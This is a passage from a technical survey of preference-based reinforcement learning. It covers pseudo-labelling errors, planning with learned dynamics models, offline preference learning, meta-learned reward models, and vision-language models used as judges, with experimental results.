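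Once the program has a ranking, it can train on the whole order or split it into pairs. Pairs worked better in most of the tests by Choi and colleagues. *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026) makes a similar comparison with an AI model as the judge.

### How self-labelling goes wrong

Pseudo-labels can also reinforce the reward model's errors, because the model is trained on labels it generated itself. Suppose the first few answers happen to favour a crouching robot, and the model comes to score a crouching clip 5 points above a standing one. Its confidence in that preference is 0.993, so the pair passes the filter, and training on every such pair in the replay buffer widens the gap.

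One human answer in favour of standing could easily correct this, because it has a slope of 0.993, while four uncropped pseudo-labels have a combined slope of 0.027. But a person may never be asked for that answer, because SURF selects questions by ensemble disagreement, and if all three reward models have made the same mistake, they don't disagree. The threshold can't help either, because it measures the model's confidence, not its accuracy.

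*PerSPL* (Xu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) shows how much damage bad pseudo-labels can do. Xu and colleagues train reward models for individual users of language models, and label a single response good if its score passes a threshold and bad if it doesn't. But comparisons don't determine the absolute level of the scores. If the two responses to one prompt score 101 and 100, and the two responses to another score 1 and 0, both comparisons can be right, but any threshold between 1 and 100 labels the worse response to the first prompt good and the better response to the second bad. Xu and colleagues therefore add a penalty that pulls the average score of each judged pair towards zero.

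On summaries of Reddit posts, with 150 human comparisons per user, the reward model predicted 69.0% of held-out human choices without pseudo-labels, 62.5% with them, and 70.9% with both pseudo-labels and the penalty. Across four settings, pseudo-labels lowered accuracy by 2.9 to 6.5 percentage points without the penalty and raised it by 0.5 to 1.8 with it. The penalty alone made almost no difference, so accuracy on held-out pairs did not reveal the problem before pseudo-labelling began. In a separate test with simulated users, the gain shrank from 3.2 points to 0.7 when the unjudged responses came entirely from unfamiliar language models.

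Other recent methods try to keep bad labels out:

- *LEASE* (2024) keeps a pseudo-label only if the model is confident and its uncertainty is low. If the uncertainty comes from an ensemble, nearly identical members would let shared errors through.
- Lee, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Semi-Supervised Preference Optimization with Limited Feedback*, train a language model only on human comparisons at first and gradually give more weight to pseudo-labels. With 1% of a preference dataset, their method beat others that had 10%.
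- *ConsistRM* (2026) combines each new label with those the same example received in earlier rounds. This filters out labels that keep changing, but not a mistake that the model makes every time.

The most direct check is to set some human answers aside and train two reward models on the rest, one with pseudo-labels and one without. If the model trained with pseudo-labels predicts the held-out answers less well, the pseudo-labels are doing harm. Average accuracy can miss confident errors, so it also helps to look only at the held-out pairs that would pass the filter. Of 60 pairs above the 0.99 threshold, a well-calibrated model should get about one wrong. If the judge makes no mistakes, three or more disagreements between model and judge would happen by chance only about 2% of the time, but if 5% of the judge's answers are mistakes, three are normal. Asking some questions twice shows how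 often the judge contradicts themselves.

These test pairs must be chosen separately from the program's usual questions. A program that asks about pairs on which its models disagree gets few human answers about the confident pairs it labels itself. One question in ten could go to a random pair that has passed the filter. If people often reject the pseudo-labels, the program should stop using them until it has more human answers. Raising the threshold may not be enough, since the crouching robot's score also rises with every round of self-labelling.

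## Using a learned model of the environment

Almost all the questions so far have been about things the agent actually did, so a robot has to fall down the stairs before a person can mark the fall as bad. A dynamics model, which is a network that predicts the next state from the current state and an action, removes this requirement. A program can feed each prediction back in as the next starting state to predict where a sequence of actions would lead. It can then show the result to a person as a clip, or search for the sequence that earns the highest learned reward, without moving the robot.

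Here the agent acts on such predictions, whereas Metcalf and colleagues used them only to shape the inputs of the reward model. As in their method, the environment model learns from experience that no human has judged. The loss for one step is the squared distance between the predicted and the actual next state.

### Planning by the cross-entropy method

Liu, Datta and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Using Learned Dynamics Models*, present a system called MoP-RL that plans with the cross-entropy method. Before each real action, the program goes through these steps:

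1. Sample. It draws many sequences of actions from a bell-shaped distribution. Each sequence is as long as the planning horizon.
2. Imagine. The dynamics model predicts the states that each sequence would lead to.
3. Score. The reward model scores the predicted steps, and the program adds up the scores. MoP-RL also adds a bonus for states the agent has seldom visited.
4. Refit. The program keeps the best sequences, called the elites, and moves the distribution to their mean and spread.
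5. Act. After several rounds of steps 1 to 4, the agent carries out the first action of the final mean. It then observes the real state and plans again from there.

Suppose the plan is a single push, and the learned reward is highest for a push of 0.6 and falls with the square of the distance from it. The distribution starts with mean 0 and spread 1, and the program draws −1.2, −0.3, 0.4 and 1.1. The best two are 0.4 and 1.1, so the mean moves to 0.75 and the spread shrinks to 0.35. In the second round it draws 0.2, 0.55, 0.8 and 1.2. The best two are 0.55 and 0.8, so the mean moves to 0.675, close to the best push of 0.6.

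To choose each action, *UBP2* samples six rounds of 512 action sequences and keeps the 64 best each time, with a horizon of 7 or 11 steps. At the shorter horizon, that makes about 21,500 predicted steps for each real one. These predictions take computing time but no human answers. Planning again after every action keeps prediction errors from building up beyond one horizon, since each new plan starts from a state the agent has observed.

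### Asking about behaviour that never happened

Planning produces thousands of imagined sequences, and MoP-RL selects some of them for a person to compare. At one random moment in each episode, it saves a few sequences from every round of planning. It takes elites, the sequences the reward model currently rates best, from the last round and non-elites from earlier rounds, because clips from the last round alone would look too similar to compare. It then shows the person the pairs with the highest information gain. Including the elites lets the person reject bad behavior before the robot tries it.

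An earlier method, ReQueST, builds its clips for the purpose. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, search for the imagined behaviour τ that maximises

J(τ) + λ log p(τ),

where J measures how useful a label for τ would be and p(τ) is the probability of the behaviour under a model trained on real experience. With λ at zero, the clips can become incomprehensible, and with a large λ they show nothing unusual. The program makes one clip for each of four versions of J: high disagreement between reward models, high predicted reward, low predicted reward, and novelty. Clips with high predicted reward expose behaviour that the reward model wrongly rates as good. In a navigation task with simulated users, the resulting agent never entered an unsafe state, while agents trained by the older methods failed 75% of the time. The users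 labelled every step as good, unsafe or neutral, which is more work than comparing two clips.

*Preference Elicitation for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Pace, Schölkopf and colleagues, 2024) gives the clearest evidence that imagined clips can save comparisons. Its agent can't act in the environment and learns the dynamics only from recorded behaviour. For each reward model in an ensemble, the program trains the policy that would be best if that model were right. It runs these policies in the dynamics model and asks for a comparison of the two imagined clips on which the reward models disagree most. The table gives the number of comparisons, averaged over six runs, needed to get within 20 points of the best possible return on a scale of 0 to 100.

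| Simulated task | Recorded clips | Imagined clips | Real clips, if the agent could act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gridworld | 66 | 49 | 32 |
| Four rooms | 53 | 41 | 25 |
| HalfCheetah | 71 | 50 | 36 |
| Treating sepsis | 642 | 225 | 75 |

The reduction in comparisons probably comes from asking about relevant behaviour, as in QPA. Choosing uncertain pairs doesn't explain it, because the program also picked the recorded clips by disagreement. The HalfCheetah recordings show random movement, while the imagined clips show policies that might be the best. A dynamics model lets the program produce such clips when the agent can't act.

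The last column shows what errors in the model cost, though the agent that could act also collected new experience. Pace and colleagues prove that the number of comparisons needed grows at most in proportion to

1 / (ε − ε_T)²,

where ε is the shortfall in return that the designer accepts and ε_T is the part caused by errors in the dynamics model. If the designer accepts 20 points and the model accounts for 5 of them, 15 remain for errors in the reward. If the model accounts for 15, only 5 remain, and the limit on comparisons is nine times as high.

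### What MoP-RL saved

Liu and colleagues tested MoP-RL against PEBBLE in a small maze and gave each method 60 comparisons. A scripted teacher answered without errors and skipped pairs with nearly equal rewards. Each success rate comes from 16 test runs.

| Method | Training rollouts | Success |
|---|---|---|
| PEBBLE | 50 | 6% |
| PEBBLE | 100 | 81% |
| PEBBLE | 200 | 100% |
| MoP-RL | 18 | 0% |
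| MoP-RL | 24 | 56% |
| MoP-RL | 30 | 100% |
| MoP-RL with two demonstrations | 18 | 100% |

For a single user, MoP-RL needed about three times as much interaction as PEBBLE to succeed in every test. MoP-RL used 1,000 trajectories to learn the dynamics and then 30 rollouts, for a total of 1,030. PEBBLE used 150 trajectories in its exploration phase and then 200 rollouts, for a total of 350. The table lists only the 30 and 200 rollouts.

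The dynamics don't depend on anyone's preferences, so MoP-RL can reuse its model when many people want different things from the same robot. If PEBBLE's exploration is also shared across users, n users take 1,000 + 30n trajectories with MoP-RL and 150 + 200n with PEBBLE. The totals are equal at five users, and MoP-RL needs fewer trajectories with more than five. Each new user still has to answer 60 questions. The experiment shows that MoP-RL needs less interaction once its model has been trained, but it doesn't show whether MoP-RL could work with fewer answers, because both methods received the same number.

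Other tasks gave similar results. In a version of the maze where the agent sees only images, MoP-RL succeeded 25% of the time with 1,000 comparisons. PEBBLE never succeeded with the same number, even with more experience, though it wasn't designed for images and Liu and colleagues had to adapt it. When a simulated arm learned to scratch an itch from 80 comparisons, MoP-RL did better after 8 training rollouts than PEBBLE after 100, but its dynamics model had again needed far more experience beforehand (2,500 trajectories against 150).

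The two demonstrations in the table helped because the program can use a dynamics model to turn them into comparisons. It trains a policy to imitate the demonstrations, then runs the policy in the dynamics model with different amounts of randomness in its actions. It treats the less random run in each pair as better and trains the reward model on these pairs before asking a person for any comparisons. In the image maze, ten demonstrations raised the success rate from 25% to 69%.

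Learning the dynamics can also take human time if people have to collect the experience. Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*, trained a ReQueST agent to collect apples without falling off a ledge. Contractors spent 160 hours exploring the simulated arena by hand, then 10 hours judging videos generated by the learned model. They judged the videos by drawing a curve of the reward over time instead of comparing clips. Halving the judging time would have reduced total human time by only 3%. The researchers accepted the long exploration to make training safer. An ordinary agent fell more than 900 times before it learned to stay on the ledge, and ReQueST reduced unsafe events during training by a factor of 3 to 20. The ReQueST agent collected two of the three apples on average, while the ordinary agent, which trained on the true reward,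 collected all three.

### Planning towards uncertain places

*UBP2* does without a separate phase for learning the dynamics. Its agent learns the dynamics, the reward and a critic together from the first step, and it plans towards places where any of the three is uncertain. The score of a plan with H steps is

Σ γᵗ (r + λ₁σ_r + λ₂σ_d) + γᴴ (Q + λ₃σ_Q),

where the sum runs over the steps of the plan, r is the average predicted reward, and Q is the critic's estimate of the reward after the plan ends. The three σ terms measure how much the ensemble members disagree about the reward, the dynamics and the critic's estimate. The program adjusts the weights λ during training. Unlike RUNE's bonus, these terms can draw the agent towards states it has only imagined.

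The comparisons use real clips. Every reward model predicts the probability that the person will prefer the first clip in each candidate pair, and the program ranks pairs by the average of these predictions plus their standard deviation. This rule can rank an uninformative pair above an informative one. If four models predict 0.05, 0.05, 0.95 and 0.95, the information gain is high, at 0.71 bits, and the score is 0.50 + 0.45 = 0.95. If all four predict 0.97, the answer would provide almost no information, yet the score is 0.97. Swapping the two clips would lower that score to 0.03. The rule may still work because a high score usually means that the reward model rates one clip highly, so the answer checks behaviour that the planner is about to pursue.

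The tests covered ten Meta-World tasks with 500 to 10,000 comparisons each, answered by a scripted teacher. Success rates are averaged over one million training steps, so they reflect learning speed as well as final performance. *UBP2* averaged 76.1% across the tasks, Meta-Reward-Net 61.6% and RUNE 60.8%. A version of *UBP2* that planned but used no bonuses or optimistic choice of pairs averaged 62.6%. Planning with a learned model therefore gave almost no advantage on average over the other two methods unless the agent also used the model to explore.

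The team then removed one part at a time:

| Version | Average success |
|---|---|
| Full method | 76.1% |
| Without the reward bonus | 75.5% |
| Without the critic bonus | 74.3% |
| Without the dynamics bonus | 69.8% |
| Without optimistic choice of pairs | 69.3% |
| Without any of these | 62.6% |

The choice of pairs and the dynamics bonus matter most. Removing the reward bonus lowers average success by only 0.6 points, well within the variation between runs, and on Door Open the agent did better without it (84.5% against 70.7%). Exploring where the dynamics are uncertain may already lead the agent to behaviour that is new to the reward model. Removing the critic bonus has a small effect on average, but on Sweep Into it reduced success from 36.4% to 4.0%.

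As with MoP-RL, the methods had equal budgets, so these averages mostly show faster learning per step. The team tried smaller budgets on only two tasks, where the method remained effective. It also chose the planning horizon separately for each task, which would require extra answers if the judges were human. When the agent learned from images, planning lost its advantage on one of two tasks, Cheetah, where the methods without a dynamics model did better.

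### Plans that work only in imagination

A planner keeps the plans with the highest predicted reward, and some of them score well only because the model is wrong. Suppose 512 plans are equally good, but errors in the model shift each predicted total at random, with a standard deviation of 1. The best-looking plan will then appear about 3 points better than it is, and this overestimate grows as the planner tries more plans.

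*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines the failure, called model exploitation, as a pair of policies that the model and the real environment rank in opposite order. It proves that when the agent can choose from a continuous range of policies, such a pair exists for essentially every imperfect model. But the reversal may be too small to matter. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the model and reality can't both favour opposite policies by more than

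δ / (1 − γ)²,

where δ is the largest error in the model's probabilities for the next state and γ is the discount factor. For δ = 0.001, the limit is 0.1 when γ is 0.9 and 10 when γ is 0.99. The highest possible returns are 10 and 100, so the possible reversal grows from 1% of the maximum to 10%. This may be one reason why a longer planning horizon didn't always help *UBP2*. On Sweep Into, going from 7 steps to 11 cut success from 36.4% to 15.0%. Longer sequences are also harder to search with the same number of samples, however.

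When the planner exploits errors in the learned dynamics model, imagined and real returns diverge. Researchers can test for this by having the agent occasionally carry out a whole plan without replanning, then scoring the imagined and real states with the same reward model. If the imagined states score 8 points and the real ones score 3, the dynamics model is wrong, because the reward model was the same in both cases. If both score 8 but people dislike the real clip, the reward model is wrong and needs more comparisons. A small shortfall is normal, since the planner picks plans with high predicted returns. A shortfall that grows during training, or appears mainly on the highest-scoring plans, means that the planner is exploiting the dynamics model's errors.

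An agent that can act will correct some of these errors as it tries its plan, records what happens and trains the dynamics model on the result. The dynamics bonus in *UBP2* therefore sends the agent to places where the model most needs correcting. An agent with only recorded data can't correct its model this way, so Pace and colleagues subtract the uncertainty about the dynamics from the score. In a small test, their agent did worse without this penalty. But penalties can also hurt performance. When *UBP2* turned its bonuses into penalties after training, success on Drawer Open fell from 77.7% to 30.8%.

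### Asking people which clip is possible

People can often see when a dynamics model is wrong, such as when a robot passes through a wall in an imagined clip. But when asked which clip is better, they may prefer that one because the robot reaches the goal sooner. In *RENEW*, Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy (2026) instead ask people which clip is more realistic, and use the answers to train the dynamics model itself.

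One method keeps the Bradley–Terry formula but replaces the total reward of a clip with the log-probability that the dynamics model gives to its transitions. For single-step clips with probabilities p and q, the predicted chance that a person judges the first more realistic is p / (p + q). Suppose the model gives probability 0.2 to an object stopping at a wall and 0.6 to it passing through. The predicted chance that a person judges the stop more realistic is then 25%. If the person does choose the stop, training raises the probability of stopping relative to passing through.

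Learning a dynamics model from human comparisons takes many comparisons. For each state and action, a reward model has to learn one number, while a dynamics model has to learn a probability for every possible next state. One recorded step in a 10 × 10 maze shows the correct contents of all 100 squares, whereas one comparison supplies at most one bit. Starting from scratch, the method needed about a million comparisons to reach about the same error as a model trained on 1,000 recorded steps.

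RENEW reduces the number of human comparisons needed by starting from a trained model and asking mostly about states where an ensemble of dynamics models disagrees. The main experiment used 100,000 labels, which would take a person 83 to 139 hours at 3 to 5 seconds each. On a small sliding-tile puzzle, RENEW cut the error from 1.32 to 0.21, compared with 0.42 when the questions started from random states. On Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, RENEW improved the trained model, while questions from random states made it worse.

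Repairing a model that is already mostly right seems to need fewer labels. In a 10 × 10 maze, 1,600 labels raised the share of correctly predicted transitions from 87.6% to 97.2% when RENEW chose the questions, compared with 93.2% when they were random. Each time the judge picked the most realistic of four candidates, it provided three labels, so this took about 530 choices. The judge was a program that knew the true dynamics and could detect errors too small for a person to see. Such errors are common when states consist of continuous quantities like position and speed, because the imagined next states then differ only slightly. RENEW's choice of questions was also less reliable with such states. On a task where a car has to climb a hill, the error after 100,000 labels was 0.0050 with RENEW and 0.0004 with random questions.

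## Using recorded behaviour, related tasks and AI judges before asking a person

A dynamics model trained only on recordings can't correct its own mistakes, but people can also compare clips from the recordings, which is a simpler way to use them. Recordings can replace some human answers, as can reward functions for similar tasks or an AI model that can judge pictures, if the project has them. It is easy to overstate the saving, because an agent that learns from recordings sometimes does well with no human answers at all.

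### Questions drawn from recordings

In offline preference learning, people compare clips from a fixed dataset, and the agent never acts during training. Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023), in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, use ensemble disagreement or information gain to choose which pairs of clips to show, and fit a reward model to the answers. After the last comparison, the reward model scores every recorded step, and an offline reinforcement-learning algorithm learns a policy from the scored recordings.

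An algorithm that learns only from recorded behaviour can't try an action to see what happens. Most such algorithms are therefore pessimistic, meaning they assign low values to actions and states that the recordings don't cover.

The recordings don't have to show the desired behaviour. In one dataset, a ball travelled between random points in an open square. One of the researchers compared clips of it, and the agent learned to circle the square continuously. No recording contained a full circle, but the agent had joined parts of different journeys. In another dataset, a cart moved at random and its pole was upright for 23 of 200 steps on average. After training on comparisons, the agent kept the pole upright for 111 steps.

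### What ten answers can do

Choosing questions by disagreement can waste them on parts of the recordings that no good policy would visit. *OPRIDE* instead looks at disagreement about value, the total reward that should follow from a state. It trains two reward models on the answers so far, and a value function for each. If V₁ and V₂ are the two value functions, the program asks about the clips A and B with the largest

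|(V₁(A) − V₂(A)) − (V₁(B) − V₂(B))|.

Suppose V₁ gives two clips values of 9 and 4, and V₂ gives them 3 and 8. The score is |6 − (−4)| = 10, and the answer will show which function orders the clips correctly. If V₁ gives 9 and 8 and V₂ gives 5 and 4, the score is |4 − 4| = 0. The functions agree on the difference between the clips and disagree only on their absolute values, which a comparison can't reveal.

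Using values also gives more weight to disagreements that last over many steps. With a discount factor of 0.99, two reward models that differ by 0.1 at every later step can differ by 10 in value, while a difference of 1 on a single move that ends the episode changes the value by only 1.

After so few answers, some of the learned rewards will be far too high, and the agent would pursue them. To limit this, *OPRIDE* also lowers the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.7 for the 30% of steps where the value estimates vary most. A reward ten steps later then counts for 3% of its size instead of 90%.

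The team tested this on 24 Meta-World tasks, using ten answers per task. Each dataset contained 1,000 episodes, and in 950 of them the robot had acted at random 80% of the time. On a scale where 100 is roughly expert performance, *OPRIDE* averaged 61. An earlier method, Information Directed Reward Learning, averaged 53, and Shin and colleagues' method, choosing by disagreement, averaged 33.

On seven of the tasks, the team also tested the choice of questions separately. With the lower discount, the average score was 58 with random questions, 57 with questions chosen by disagreement and 83 with questions chosen by value differences. About two thirds of the gain from using value differences instead of random questions came from two tasks, Sweep and Peg Insert. More answers often helped too. On Hammer, the score was 50 with ten answers, 76 with twenty and 80 with a hundred.

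Part of this advantage may come from the settings. On Faucet Close, *OPRIDE* scored 73 with a lowered discount of 0.7, but the five other values tested gave scores of 55 to 61, below the 61.5 for Information Directed Reward Learning. Choosing the best setting requires knowing how well the agent performs, and a project without a true reward would need people to judge that.

The team also tested *OPRIDE* on five Atari games, with 15 people each making 50 comparisons per game. It did best on all five, scoring 257 points in Breakout against 154 for the runner-up. This suggests that the method works with human judges, but the test used up to 750 answers per game, so it gives little evidence of how well the method would work with only ten.

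Asking people more questions can't make up for poor recordings. *OPRIDE* proves an error bound in which one term shrinks as people answer more questions. The other terms shrink only with more recordings, and they are larger when the recordings rarely show the states that a good policy would visit.

### How far an agent gets with no answers

Shin and colleagues took 17 datasets from D4RL, a standard collection of recorded behaviour, and replaced the true reward with the same number at every step. A constant reward contains no information about the task, yet by their measure, performance dropped substantially on only five datasets.

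The table compares constant rewards with rewards learned from a scripted teacher's answers. Scores are scaled so that 0 is a policy that acts at random and 100 is the result of training on the true reward, averaged over three runs.

| Dataset | Constant reward | Learned, random questions | Learned, questions by disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze, small | 13 | 78 | 94 |
| Maze, medium | −16 | 72 | 86 |
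| Halfcheetah, medium quality | 97 | 102 | 103 |
| Hopper, medium quality | 104 | 90 | 94 |
| Hopper, mixed quality | 108 | 98 | 98 |

In the mazes, 10 to 15 answers made a large difference. On Hopper, a one-legged robot, a constant reward scores 104, so a score of 94 is not evidence of a saving in comparisons. The constant reward's high score may be partly due to the learning algorithm, which imitates the recordings when all rewards are zero. The algorithm also did much worse on expert recordings of Halfcheetah than on mediocre ones, even with the true reward (468 points against 4,096), so it didn't always make good use of the reward.

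Other algorithms show the same effect. Li, Misra and colleagues (2023), in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, trained about 16,000 agents with five algorithms. They used rewards that were zero, random or the true reward with its sign reversed. On many datasets the agents still learned good policies, and a few did better than agents trained on the true reward.

Li and colleagues attribute this to both pessimism and the way people collect data. A recording of Hopper stops when the robot falls, so in the long recordings it hops well. Suppose every recorded step has a reward of zero and the algorithm assigns −1 to each step beyond the data. With a discount factor of 0.99, a fall after 50 steps has a value of −0.99⁵⁰ × 100 = −61, and a fall after 500 steps has a value of −0.7. The agent learns to stay up because it avoids situations the recordings don't cover.

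The effect is weaker when an agent can stay within the data in many ways. Hopper recordings from a mixture of policies include both good and poor hopping, and agents trained on them with wrong rewards generally did worse than agents trained with the true reward. Halfcheetah recordings all have the same length, so length gives no clue about which behaviour is good, and agents trained with wrong rewards mostly did no better than imitating the recordings.

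*OPRIDE* ran this check on seven of its tasks. The next table also includes the main experiment's results for choosing by disagreement.

| Task | Zero reward | Random reward | Reversed reward | Disagreement, ten answers | *OPRIDE*, ten answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push | 58 | 34 | 5 | 11 | 59 |
| Push Wall | 82 | 80 | 18 | 7 | 102 |
| Soccer | 33 | 41 | 44 | 34 | 45 |
| Hammer | 38 | 46 | 23 | 16 | 50 |
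| Disassemble | 9 | 17 | 10 | 8 | 27 |
| Sweep | 29 | 29 | 25 | 7 | 79 |
| Coffee Push | 8 | 6 | 1 | 2 | 59 |

On Sweep and Coffee Push, the agent clearly learned from the ten answers. On Push and Soccer, *OPRIDE* barely improved on a reward with no information, though its score on Push rose to 83 with thirty answers. Choosing comparisons by disagreement did worse than a zero reward on six of the seven tasks, so outperforming that method does not show that another method used its answers well. A better baseline is the best of the wrong rewards, which can be found without human answers.

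### Starting from earlier tasks

A robot that has learned to open windows and drawers has already needed a reward for reaching and pulling a handle. Hejna and Sadigh (2022), in *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL*, use earlier tasks like these to prepare a reward model that adapts to a new task after a few comparisons. They use meta-learning, which means training a network to learn quickly. If Dᵢ holds the comparisons for earlier task i and L is the usual cross-entropy loss, each training step changes the network's weights ψ to

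ψ − β ∇ Σᵢ L(ψ − α ∇L(ψ, Dᵢ), Dᵢ).

The inner part, ψ − α∇L, gives the weights after one small gradient step of size α on task i. The outer part adjusts the starting weights so that the average loss across tasks is low after this step. Suppose half the earlier tasks required pushing a block to the left and half to the right. A single reward model fitted to all of them would rate both directions equally. Meta-learning instead searches for starting weights that already respond to the block's position, so that a few answers are enough to teach the model which direction to reward.

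On a new task, the program works like PEBBLE, except that it skips the exploration phase and starts from the prepared reward model. After each batch of answers, it goes back to the prepared weights and adapts them again using every answer so far. Continuing from the latest weights instead gave worse results on the robot-arm tasks.

Hejna and Sadigh trained the reward model on ten Meta-World tasks, then tested it on six others with a scripted teacher. The teacher gave 200 answers for Window Close and Door Close, 500 for Door Unlock and Button Press, 1,000 for Drawer Open and 2,500 for Sweep Into. On all but Button Press, the agent performed as well as one trained on the true reward. Halving the number of answers made almost no difference on three of the tasks. In a separate test, a simulated Cheetah learned to run at a new speed from about 100 answers, while PEBBLE still performed worse after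 1,000.

The paper describes this as a twentyfold reduction, but it compares against the largest budgets in the original PEBBLE experiments, not the smallest that would have worked. In the later tests of RUNE, PEBBLE reached 94% on Window Close with 1,000 answers and 94% on Drawer Open with 5,000. Compared with those budgets, the reduction is about fivefold.

Preparing the reward model also took 1.5 million comparisons, from ten tasks with 25 variations each and 6,000 comparisons per variation. A program answered them from known reward functions. At 3 to 5 seconds per answer, people would have needed 1,250 to 2,080 hours. A project without reward functions for its earlier tasks can still produce comparisons if it has trained policies for them. For each task, it can count behaviour from that task's policy as better than behaviour from the other policies. A project with neither would have to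 pay people to answer these comparisons too.

The new tasks in these tests were close to the old ones. The Meta-World tasks used the same arm and similar objects, and the Cheetah's new speed of 1.5 metres per second lay between speeds it had practised. Hejna and Sadigh expect a reward model trained from scratch to do better than an adapted one on a very different task, but they did not test this. They saw a milder version of the problem on Door Close. A robot can close the door by slamming its arm into it, but the prepared reward model gave higher rewards for grasping the handle first, as the earlier tasks had required.

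They also trained policies in simulation with 200 or 2,000 scripted answers and ran them on a real arm. The arm stopped closer to its target than with PEBBLE in all four tests. In the two reaching tests, it was 6 centimetres away on average, compared with 11 and 13 for PEBBLE. But the researchers defined success as coming within 2.5 centimetres for reaching and 5 for pushing a block, and the average distance exceeded these limits in every test.

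### An AI model as the judge

An AI judge needs no earlier tasks, only a description of the goal. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *RL-VLM-F*, replaced the human judge entirely with a vision-language model. The agent learns as in PEBBLE, but the program asks its questions as follows:

1. It draws two random images from the agent's experience.
2. The AI model describes how well each image meets the goal, such as "minimize the distance between the cube and the hole".
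3. The program sends this description back to the model and asks which image is better, or whether there is no clear difference.
4. It discards undecided pairs and trains the reward model on the rest.

Asking for the description first led to better agents on three of the four tasks where the team tried both ways, but it takes two model calls per pair.

Across seven simulated tasks, with five runs each, agents trained on AI answers did at least as well as agents trained on scripted answers on every task except Fold Cloth, and did better on Sweep Into. The benchmark's reward function for Sweep Into also rewards grasping the cube, which the robot doesn't need to do to push it into the hole, while the AI judge was given only the stated goal.

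The AI models were Gemini-Pro and GPT-4V, both from 2023. The team made judging easier by hiding the robot in the Meta-World images so that the models could focus on the object. Hiding the robot is simple in a simulator but requires image editing in the real world. The method also requires a single image to show how well the task is going, and an image of a walking robot doesn't reveal whether it is limping.

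Like people, the judge was more accurate when the two images differed more. A later method, *SPEAR*, uses a model to predict from visual features whether the AI judge will be able to answer. It multiplies this estimate by the pair's expected information, so it favours questions that are informative and answerable.

Researchers disagree about whether to ask an AI judge for comparisons or ratings. Wang and colleagues also asked it to rate single images from 0 to 1, and the agents did worse on every task than with comparisons. On Open Drawer, most of the ratings were zero, so the reward model learned to predict zero everywhere. However, *Enhancing Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning to Effectively Leverage Feedback from Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports that ratings use the judge's feedback more efficiently than comparisons do. Wang and colleagues' poor results may therefore come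 from how they collected and used the ratings, not from ratings themselves.

Another option is to train a judge specifically for robot videos. *VLP* (2025) builds its training comparisons from how well the robot in each video carries out a task and whether the video matches a written instruction. The judge can then label videos for tasks and instructions that were not in its training data.

However, a written goal doesn't contain everything a person wants. An AI judge can detect that a cube is closer to a hole, but it can't account for a particular user's dislike of sudden movements near a cup of coffee if the description leaves that out. The judge can replace human answers that follow from the description, but people still have to supply the rest.

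### Sending doubtful pairs to people

A program can let an AI model compare each pair of clips first and ask people only about the pairs where its answer seems unreliable. Those pairs are hard to recognise, and the model's own confidence is a poor guide. *DAPPER* (2025) notes that vision-language models are often overconfident when they choose between clips.

Ghosh, Raychaudhuri and colleagues (2025), in *Preference VLM*, compare the AI model's answer with the reward model's prediction instead. Their AI judge measures how closely each frame of a clip matches the task description, adds up the results and picks the clip with the higher total. If the reward model gives this answer a probability of p, the program calculates

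D = −ln p.

When the reward model agrees with the answer, D is small. The program uses two thresholds to sort the answers. With thresholds of 0.7 and 4, for example, it would work like this:

| Probability the reward model gives to the AI's answer | D | What the program does |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.11 | Keeps the AI's answer |
| 0.30 | 1.20 | Adds the pair to the pool for people |
| 0.01 | 4.61 | Reverses the AI's answer |

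People judge as large a random sample from the pool as the budget allows. The lower threshold includes an allowance for uncertainty that shrinks during training, because the reward model's predictions are less reliable at the start.

The human answers train the reward model and adjust two small layers on top of the AI judge, whose main network stays fixed. The program also trains these layers on unjudged behaviour by having them predict which action led from one image to the next. This helps the judge detect differences that matter for the robot's movements.

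On five Meta-World tasks, Ghosh and colleagues matched or exceeded the success rates of existing methods with as few as half the human answers those methods needed. Reusing the adjusted judge on other tasks reduced the number of human answers further.

### Errors that more labels repeat

AI answers are cheap enough to collect by the million, but collecting more of them removes only some of their errors. Suppose an AI judge answers 80% of questions correctly and makes its mistakes at random. If it answers 25 similar questions independently, the majority is wrong only about four times in 10,000. A reward model trained on its answers learns a reward gap of ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39 in favour of the correct option.

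The second judge is always right, except when the robot's arm hides the handle, which happens in a fifth of the pairs. It then always picks the wrong clip. With more answers about these pairs, the reward model more reliably gives a higher reward for hiding the handle, and the agent learns to hide it. In terms of the Bradley–Terry model, the judge answers according to R + b, where R is the reward people have in mind and b is the judge's bias. As the number of answers grows, the reward model approaches R + b, not R.

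Having several AI models vote helps only when their mistakes are independent. Models trained on similar images and text may misread an image in the same way and all vote for the wrong answer.

Routing can miss these errors too. A reward model trained on the second judge's answers soon reproduces its errors about hidden handles. D is then small for those pairs, so the program keeps the answers and never shows the pairs to a person. If the judge occasionally gets one of these pairs right, the reward model's prediction differs, and the program may reverse the correct answer. Something similar happens when a reward model trains on its own pseudo-labels, but here the error comes from the judge and is present from the first answer.

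One way to limit the damage is to use the AI judge only to speed up learning. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) turns AI comparisons into a potential Φ, a score for how promising each state is. In potential-based shaping, the agent receives the task's own reward plus γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) for each move from s to s′. Over a long episode, the extra terms add up to

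Σ γᵗ (γΦ(sₜ₊₁) − Φ(sₜ)) = −Φ(s₀),

because each state's potential cancels out except that of the starting state. Every policy gets the same extra total, so the judge's mistakes can slow learning but can't change which policy is best. This works only if the task already has a correct reward, even if it is just a signal for success at the end.

Without such a reward, people have to check some of the answers that look reliable. If the AI judge gets one kind of pair wrong and that kind makes up 2% of all pairs, 100 random checks have an 87% chance of including at least one such pair. A single disagreement could be the person's mistake, so the next few questions should cover similar pairs, such as other clips with a hidden handle. If the AI judge is wrong about most of them, people should answer all questions of that kind, and the program should remove the AI's earlier answers to them from the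 training data.

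## Language models: updating during data collection and exploring under uncertainty

Developers of language models often collect all their comparisons before training begins, using responses from the starting model. But training changes what the language model writes, so the reward model then scores text unlike the responses people compared. Christiano and colleagues encountered the same problem in Pong in 2017 and addressed it by collecting comparisons throughout training.

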